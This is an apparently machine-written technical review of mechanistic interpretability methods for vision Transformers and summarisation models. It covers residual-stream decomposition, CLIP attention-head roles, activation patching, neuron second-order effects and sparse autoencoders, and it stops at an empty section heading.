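# Mechanistic interpretability of vision and summarisation Transformers

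## What is being explained, and with which tools?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does through its internal computations. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, observe that engineers specify a model's learning process but not what it learns. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the term has both a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal account of how input becomes output, and a broad one, which covers any description of a model's internals. A published "mechanism" can therefore be anything from a picture of activations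 to an experimentally tested cause.

The field began with images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across a picture. They found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations and traced the weights that build those neurons out of simpler line detectors. They also made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels and which other researchers had begun to doubt. Some of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language from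 2021. By mid-2024, Barez and colleagues record, researchers were extracting features from language models with billions of parameters. Work on images lagged, which Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, attributed partly to missing software. Their toolkit lets researchers apply methods already used on language models to more than 75 image and video models. The image models in the toolkit are Transformers, whose design is much closer to a language model's than to InceptionV1's.

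### The Transformer as a running sum

A Transformer first turns its input into a row of tokens. Each token is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length; in text it stands for a word or a piece of one. The row then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Both add to it, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

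$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add at that token, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Applying the update from the first layer to the last layer $L$ gives

$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}\right)$$

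The final vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the components added. Elhage and colleagues showed that the attention term splits further into a sum with one term per head, so a researcher can pick one head out of a hundred or more and ask how much it contributed to the result.

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component. For a fixed input, this step is close to multiplying by a constant, so Barez and colleagues treat it as a reweighting of the contributions. More seriously, the contributions add up but do not arise independently, because each component computes its output from what earlier components have already added.

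The attention formula describes how a head moves information:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head uses learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors for all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a similarity score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the values with those weights. Another learned matrix maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while the values and the last matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, which suggests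 why a heat map of attention weights is a poor explanation on its own, since it doesn't show what information the head moves.

### From a photograph to a label

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a Transformer to images with as few changes to the model as possible. Their vision Transformer, or ViT, divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ squares of side $P$. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each of these squares holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour values per pixel), which a learned matrix maps to a vector of the model's working width, called a patch token. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch token and places before them a class token whose starting vector is the same for every image.

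That makes 197 vectors going in and 197 coming out. The final classifier uses only the class token's output vector to score every possible label. Whatever a patch contributes to the label must therefore reach the class token through attention, either directly or through other patches.

The architecture has very little spatial information built in. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. A convolutional network has neighbourhoods built into each layer, whereas any ViT token can attend to any other from the first layer. The three original sizes range from ViT-Base, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters, to ViT-Huge, with 32 layers and 632 million parameters.

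Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained supervised models, meaning models that learn from labelled images. They used up to 303 million images, and their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Interpretability work also relies on two families of models trained with other signals, and the training signal affects what the final vector is useful for.

To connect images with language, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, on 400 million image-text pairs that they collected. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion false pairs per step.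 CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so to classify an image, a user encodes the candidate class names as text and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. Some CLIP image encoders are convolutional and others are ViTs. This report is concerned with the ViTs. OpenCLIP is an open version of the same design.

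In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT with a billion parameters on a curated collection of images, without labels or captions. They then distilled it by training smaller networks to reproduce its outputs. They report that the smaller models beat OpenCLIP on most tests, at both the image and pixel level. The models output a general-purpose vector. Getting a label from it requires training a classifier on top, and there is no text encoder to translate the vector into words.

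### From an article to a summary

Summarisation involves much longer inputs than the short prompts used in most interpretability research. In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a standard collection of news stories with summaries, articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56 tokens, or just under four sentences. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version with 287,226 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,490 test pairs.

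An extractive summary consists of passages taken from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summary may contain words and phrases that the source lacks. This allows paraphrase and generalisation, but also mistakes that copying rules out. In one example from See and colleagues, an article reported that Nigeria's newly elected president expected his administration to thwart criminals, but a baseline model generated the claim that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". Researchers call a summary unfaithful when it makes claims that the source does not support.

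That error would barely change the usual automatic score, ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a generated summary and one written by a person on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. None of them compares the summary with the source. See and colleagues' best model reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.53, while simply copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.34. They also found that cutting articles down to 400 tokens could improve their model's results. News reports tend to open with their main points, so a good score on this dataset may come more from favouring early sentences than from identifying important ones.

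Their models were recurrent networks, which predate the Transformer, but encoder-decoder Transformers divide the work in the same way. The encoder processes the whole article, and the decoder writes the summary one token at a time. At every step the decoder draws on the article through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the summary so far and the keys and values come from the encoded article. Decoder-only models, such as those of the GPT family, have no separate encoder. The article and summary form one sequence, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the model writes the summary as a continuation of the article.

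A GPT-like summariser is therefore still a language model. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so tools written for language models work on it unchanged. Only its task is different, whereas in vision the input and output differ too. Joseph and colleagues point out that text is discrete while images are continuous, and that no dictionary lists all possible patches. A researcher can multiply a language model's intermediate vector by the model's output matrix and read off candidate words, but patch tokens have no such vocabulary.

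The image classifier is easier to explain in one respect, though, because it produces a single set of scores from a single vector, much like predicting one next word. A 56-token summary takes 56 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already written. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to analyse.

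### Features and circuits

An activation is any intermediate vector that the network computes. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. A direction usually involves many neurons. Single neurons would be simpler to study, but they often respond to unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find features without naming them in advance, researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP.

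Researchers agree less on what makes a direction a feature. Rai and colleagues require only that the activations encode some property of the input that a person can interpret. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to have a causal role, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the corresponding behaviour. They warn that a direction can control a behaviour without being the only place where the model represents it.

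A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. The standard example, from Elhage and colleagues' work on very small language models, involves two attention heads in different layers. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text that contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after another "D". Both heads are needed to continue the name. The earlier head stores, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". The later head, called an induction head, uses this information to locate "urs" and raise its score as the next token.

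### What each tool can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while keeping the model fixed. If a probe can tell from the vectors in layer 6 whether a picture contains an animal, then those vectors carry information about animals. The model may not use that information, however, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount studies in which probes, without careful controls, seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Probes establish correlation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends them only as a source of hypotheses.

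Attention maps are also weak evidence of how a model reaches its predictions. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments in which very different attention weights led to the same predictions, and others in which the heads with the highest weights mattered little.

Ablation can support a causal claim because it is an intervention. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop indicates that the component was necessary. Averages are safer because the rest of the network may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, so the drop may come from the unusual input rather than the missing component. A small drop is harder to interpret. An ablation study that Kadem and Zheng describe tested all 144 heads of the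 language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed very little. However, if two heads do the same job, removing one has almost no effect, even though removing both may severely damage performance.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark they name, so any shift must come from that difference. Ablating the component that produces the activation would disturb everything the component does, including whatever it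 contributes to the grammar.

The direction of the copy determines what the result means. A run is clean if the model shows the behaviour in question and corrupted if it does not. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

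In a made-up example of an image classifier, two attention heads, A and B, and an MLP, C, add to the class token. The score for the label "cat" is the dot product of the final class-token vector with a set of weights for that label. For simplicity, the example ignores layer normalisation and assumes that the starting vector contributes nothing. The final vector is then the sum of what A, B and C add, so the score is the sum of their separate contributions.

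| Contribution to the score for "cat" | Photograph of a cat | Photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +4 | −1 |
| Head B | +1 | +1 |
| MLP C | +2 | +0.5 |
| Total | 7 | 0.5 |

A researcher runs the model on the dog photograph and replaces head A's output with the one saved from the cat. If C takes no input from A, the score becomes 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which restores 5 of the 6.5 points that separate the two photographs, or 77%. Patching head B changes nothing, because B adds one point for each photograph. Setting B to zero while the model processes the cat lowers the score from 7 to 6. So B contributes to the score but doesn't help tell the two photographs apart, which the researcher could not have learned from ablation alone.

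Now suppose that C does take input from A. When A is patched, C recomputes its output, and if that output returns to +2, the score rises to 7. Head A then accounts for 5 points directly and another 1.5 through C. Ordinary patching measures only the total effect. Separating the two routes requires patching just the connection between A and C.

The effects of components are not always additive. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component that activates only when two earlier ones are both right. Noising finds both earlier components, but denoising misses them, because restoring one in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still wrong. If either one is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising misses them. Language models do contain such redundancy. When researchers disable an important head, backup heads can partly take over. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite,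 backup heads made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so an ablation would reveal only the remaining 0.3.

A component can also pass a sufficiency test without showing where the model computes a behaviour. A late component carries the results of everything before it, so overwriting the class token's vector after the last layer will always restore the label. A proposed circuit has to pass a harder test, in which researchers corrupt every component outside it at once and measure how much of the behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a summary. A circuit with high faithfulness may still include unnecessary components, and the result holds only for the kind of inputs tested. A circuit that separates cats from dogs in sharp, well-lit photographs might fail on blurred ones, so researchers would need to test it on those separately.

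## What does each layer and attention head add to an image's representation?

Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can split an image's final vector into each component's contribution using one ordinary run of the model. This contribution is the component's direct effect, the part of its output that reaches the end of the network without passing through a later component. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this method to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. It suits CLIP well because the contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so researchers can compare them directly with words.

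### Splitting CLIP's image vector

CLIP's image encoder is a ViT followed by a learned matrix $P$, which maps the final class token into the space that images and texts share. Multiplying the previous section's sum for the final vector by $P$ gives the representation of an image $I$:

$$M(I) = P h_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a_{\text{cls}}^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P f_{\text{cls}}^{l}$$

The first term is the same for every image. The others are the direct effects of the attention layers and the MLPs. Each attention term splits further, because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens:

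$$P a_{\text{cls}}^{l} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,k}, \qquad c_{i,l,k} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,k}\, W^{l,k}\, h_i^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,k}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $k$ of layer $l$, and $W^{l,k}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Summing $c_{i,l,k}$ over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing it over layers and heads gives the contribution of one image position. ViT-L/14, the model that Gandelsman and colleagues studied most closely, has 24 layers of 16 heads and uses 257 tokens for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image produces nearly 100,000 of these vectors. The dot product of any one of them with the vector for "a photo of a dog" measures how far it moves the image's representation towards that description.

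Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before applying $P$, CLIP subtracts the final vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation during the run and treat them as constants. They fold the scaling into $P$ and divide the remaining shift equally among the $c_{i,l,k}$ terms, so the pieces add up to the vector the model produced. The equal division is only a convention. Actually deleting a component would also change the standard deviation and so rescale all the other pieces. The normalisation at the start of each layer causes less trouble because it affects a head's input, not how its output enters the sum.

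### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of CLIP matter by replacing their direct effects with averages over ImageNet's validation images and measuring classification accuracy. Averaging all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B/16. Averaging every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when they averaged those four as well. In ViT-L/14, most of the direct effect therefore comes from the 64 heads in the last four layers, out of 384 in total.

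This intervention is weaker than ordinary ablation because it changes a component's term in the final sum, while later layers still receive the component's original output. The last four layers of CLIP still compute their outputs from those of the first 20, so the result doesn't mean that the model could work without the earlier layers.

### Describing a head in words

Gandelsman and colleagues described the 64 late heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with one head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, generated by prompting ChatGPT. TextSpan takes the dot product of each description's text vector with the head's contribution to every image, and selects the description whose dot products vary most across images. It then removes the selected description's direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining text vectors, and repeats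 the search.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows why the removal matters. Suppose that a head's contributions to four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.8, 0.6) and "large" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "orange" and 1 for "large", so TextSpan selects "red" first. The variance for "orange" is high mostly because "orange" resembles "red", so removing the first dimension lowers it to 0.36. The variance for "large" stays at 1, so TextSpan selects "large" second.

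For some heads, the top descriptions all concern one property. These are examples from ViT-L/14, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Layer, head | Among the top five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | charcoal gray; sepia-toned photograph; red | Colour |
| 22, 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | Shape |
| 21, 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | Geographic location |
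| 23, 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | Counting |
| 22, 8 | the letters V, F and D | Letters |
| 20, 10 | a bowl; nostalgic pathways; a laptop | None apparent |

When Gandelsman and colleagues projected each late head's contribution onto 60 text directions and replaced everything else with its average, CLIP ViT-L/14 kept most of its accuracy, classifying 72.77% of images correctly. Descriptions from ChatGPT worked better than common English words or random directions. This supports the claim that the text directions together capture most of what matters for classification. It is weaker support for any single head's label, because 60 directions can cover a head's output even if the first five suggest the wrong name.

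Many heads resemble the last row of the table. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the role may only appear when several heads act together, or the pool may lack the right description. The pool's limits affect the clear cases too, because after seeing early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head that tracks a property nobody thought of would have been less likely to look specialised.

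### Removing the location heads

If the labels are right, removing the location heads should make CLIP less sensitive to where a photograph was taken. The Waterbirds dataset suits this test because it combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as a landbird on water. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

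Gandelsman and colleagues identified the location heads by reading the TextSpan descriptions, then replaced those heads' direct effects with averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
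| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The detailed results for ViT-L/14 fit the heads' labels. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on landbirds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on waterbirds over land, but changed by at most one point on birds over their usual backgrounds. Results for the other two models support the labels less. In ViT-H/14, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, and in ViT-B/16 the labelled heads beat the best random draw by only about five points.

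Removing random heads also produced a ten-point gain in ViT-L/14, so an improvement after removing a head does not prove that its label is correct. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) also reports better CLIP performance after searching for harmful heads without using text labels. The stronger evidence in the Waterbirds test is that the gains occurred in the two groups where location misleads the model.

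### Do the head roles hold up?

Later work found similar heads in other CLIP models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP and identified heads for location, environment and colour. Larger models were generally easier to interpret. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduced a score for how well a head's descriptions agree with the concept assigned to it, which makes the labelling less dependent on one reader's impression. Both start from TextSpan's output, so they also depend on the pool of descriptions. Basile and colleagues (2025) instead studied the geometry of head outputs and, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), also found late heads that read letters.

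The most direct challenge is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which concludes that attention heads in a ViT are "minimally specialized". For each image, it tested whether a few of a layer's 12 heads accounted for most of the contribution to the classification, using random groups of the layer's hidden dimensions as a baseline. The contribution was slightly more concentrated among real heads than among random groups, but the difference was well within the variation between images.

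The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of specialisation. Every photograph has colours, a setting and some number of objects, so a colour head and a location head could both contribute to every image, and the concentration test would count neither as specialised. The test does undermine the idea that each classification depends on a small set of heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) also argues that each head must encode several concepts, because CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads. A label such as "colour" is therefore best read as describing the main way a head's output varies.

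More favourable evidence comes from LLaVA, a related model that answers questions about images. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that intervening on a few selected heads in LLaVA significantly disrupted image classification. But those heads are in LLaVA's language model, so the result doesn't test the roles that Gandelsman and colleagues assigned to heads in CLIP's image encoder.

### What the MLP neurons contribute through later heads

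The MLPs' small direct effect raised the question of what they do. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed their outputs one step further. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. When neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ at token $i$, it adds that number times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the token. Later attention heads may then copy the addition to the class token. The sum over all these routes is the neuron's second-order effect:

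$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',k}(I)\; P W^{l',k} w^{l,n}$$

A neuron's effect depends on the image only through activations and attention weights. In ViT-B/32, a 12-layer CLIP model, replacing these effects with their averages hurt performance most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared space approximated it well. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore described each neuron as a weighted sum of texts. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy approached its original level.

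The descriptions often mixed several concepts. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht, and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats. If such overlaps are real, adding one concept to a picture should make CLIP more likely to choose another. The test used generated images that contained the overlapping concepts, with any that showed the wrong object removed by hand. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog images as "deer", against at most 6.3 for the comparison methods. For the other four pairs of classes, between 5.3 and 8 images were misclassified as intended. These rates are low, but each is higher than any comparison method achieved on the same pair.

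A decomposition records what a component contributes in the intact model, but the study also shows that the model may lose much less without that component. When the researchers replaced the second-order effects of layer 9's neurons with their averages in the final sum, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they did the same to the neurons' activations in the running model, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, because later layers partly compensated.

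The calculation leaves out a neuron's indirect effects, such as activating another neuron or changing where a later head attends by altering its queries and keys. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders on CLIP and DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2) to trace longer routes in which early colour and shape features feed later object features. Direct effects would miss those early contributions.

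### Models without a text encoder

Outside CLIP, the pieces of an image vector have no text vectors to be compared with. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) first wrote an algorithm that works backwards from a model's final vector and splits every linear operation into its parts, so that it applies to designs more complicated than the standard ViT. They then trained a separate linear map for each component, so that the mapped pieces of an image add up to a vector close in direction to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation. Without this penalty, a component that varies mainly with shape might appear, after mapping, to vary mainly with texture.

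Researchers can use the classifier DeiT to check these text descriptions because its output matrix contains a vector for each ImageNet class. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on those class vectors, then again after mapping the components into CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% of a component's descriptions matched exactly between the two runs, compared with 8% when all components shared one map. Some of the rest were near matches, but agreement was low enough that a text label for a single head in such a model is only a guess.

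Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components encoded the same feature, and that in larger models a component might not respond strongly to any feature except in combination with others. For each feature, they therefore ranked components by how closely each one's contribution followed the whole representation. The ranking picked out useful groups of components. Given an image of a handbag with a leopard print, those ranked highest for "pattern" retrieved pictures of leopards. The search compared images in the model's own space, so CLIP influenced only the choice of components.

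The importance of the last few layers depended on how the model was trained. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy fell quickly to zero when the researchers averaged these layers. In models trained on ImageNet itself, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after they had averaged more than half of the layers.

For supervised classifiers, the class labels can replace text altogether. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, multiplied intermediate tokens by the matrix $E$ that a classifier normally applies only to the final class token:

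$$p_i^{l} = E\,h_i^{l}$$

The result is a score for every class at every token and layer. In the last layer of a supervised ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patch tokens, even though training had never applied $E$ to them. This information came from other patches. Blocking attention between patch tokens cut the share to 0.12%, whereas blocking attention from patches to the class token had no effect.

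Vilas and colleagues found that the MLPs in the second-to-last layer make strong class-related updates. The class token can still collect those updates from the patches through the last attention layer. This route is much like the second-order effects in CLIP.

This projection can describe a representation only in terms of the model's classes, so it can express "zebra" but not "striped" unless stripes are a class. It may also miss information that earlier layers store in directions $E$ does not read. Probes could decode the class more accurately than the projection in some inner layers, but their scores did not predict which patches the classifier relied on, a weakness of probing that Belinkov described.

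### What a heat map over patches shows

The oldest way to look inside a ViT is to colour each patch by the attention it receives from the class token. Such a map covers only one layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines all of them. It averages the attention matrix over the heads of each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $\mathbb{1}$ to represent the residual stream carrying each token forward, and multiplies the results:

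$$R = \tilde{A}^{L}\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{l} + \mathbb{1}\right)$$

The class token's row of $R$ gives a weight for each patch. Neither map accounts for the values that the heads move or for the MLPs. Both maps are also the same whether the question is why the model answered "dog" or why it rejected "cat".

In the CLIP decomposition, the dot product of a text vector with the contribution of position $i$ measures how much that position moved the image's representation towards the text. Gandelsman and colleagues used maps of these dot products to outline objects in 4,276 ImageNet images, and classified 75.21% of pixels correctly as object or background. Raw attention reached 65.67% and rollout 60.63%.

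This score measures whether a map falls on the object, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a classifier recognised waterbirds by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. Vilas and colleagues found that context carries class information. After they removed every patch that showed the object, the correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of the remaining patch tokens.

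By the late layers, each token also contains information from outside its own image patch, and some tokens hardly describe their own patch, as a later section explains. A bright square shows which token a head read from, but the information in that token may have come from another part of the image.

Removing patches gives more direct evidence of which patches a prediction depends on. Vilas and colleagues scored each patch by how much the correct class would strengthen in the class token if attention to that patch increased, then deleted patches in order of their scores. ViT-B/32's accuracy held steady or improved with up to 60% of the lowest-scoring patches removed. Deleting the highest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy faster than deleting patches at random.

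## How are readable features extracted from image models?

Descriptions of CLIP's neurons mixed unrelated things, such as limousines and pinstriped suits, and many of its attention heads had no apparent role. This may be because neurons and heads are the wrong units to describe. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that each stand for one visual property. This approach assumes that the model stores properties as directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this assumption and then argues that it may be only partly true.

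### Why neurons mix unrelated properties

A single neuron can respond to unrelated properties. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and represents "fur" by the direction (0.6, 0.8), "wheel" by (0.8, −0.6) and "sky" by (−1, 0), where the two numbers are the changes in the first and second neuron. The first neuron rises for both fur and wheels, so the images that activate it most would show animals and cars, although the model represents the two properties in separate directions. Nothing in training forces a direction to line up with a single neuron, and a layer with two neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each of three properties.

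The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. It holds that an activation $a$ of length $d$ can be written as $a = zD$, where the $c$ rows of the dictionary $D$ are directions of length 1 and $z$ contains the strength of each feature, under three conditions:

$$c \gg d, \qquad \max_{i \neq j} |D_i D_j^{\top}| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad |\text{supp}(z)| \leq k \ll c$$

There are many more features than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and at most $k$ features are active at once. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so "sky" and "wheel" overlap heavily in the example. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more. Their small overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active together.

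### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, finding a model's features means finding the dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a common type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) called TopK:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is one token's activation. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and computes a score for each of $f$ features. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to the offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

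Suppose the two-neuron layer has an activation of (3, 2), the offset is (1, 1), and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. Subtracting the offset from the activation leaves (2, 1).

| Feature | Score | Kept with k = 2 | Kept with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheel | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sky | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | | (3, 2) | (2.2, 2.6) |

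With two active features, the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, as two parts fur and one part wheel. With only one, the error is (0.8, −0.6), which has a squared length of 1. The squared length of (2, 1) is 5, so 20% of the variance remains unexplained.

The formula can wrongly keep a feature whose score is negative. For example, if an image of nothing but sky has activation (0, 1), the scores are −0.6, −0.8 and 1, and TopK with $k = 2$ keeps "sky" and a negative amount of "fur". *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) avoids this by applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

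Training has no labels to work from. It adjusts the encoder, decoder and offset to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|_2^2, \qquad \epsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term trains dead features, which never reach the top $k$ and so would not otherwise improve, to reproduce the remaining error through their own reconstruction $\hat{\epsilon}$. In the residual replacement study, $\alpha$ is 1/32, so the second term has a small influence.

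The researcher must choose the dictionary size $f$ and the number of active features $k$. Raising either one reduces the error, but a larger dictionary takes longer to examine and a larger $k$ makes each token's description longer. Since no standard values exist for ViTs, the study trained SAEs with many combinations on a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and fitted a formula that predicts the error from $f$ and $k$. The formula accounted for at least 99% of the variation in error in every model and layer. The study then chose settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a larger $f$ or $k$ to meet this standard, except for the last two, which needed smaller values.

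### How many features does a patch need?

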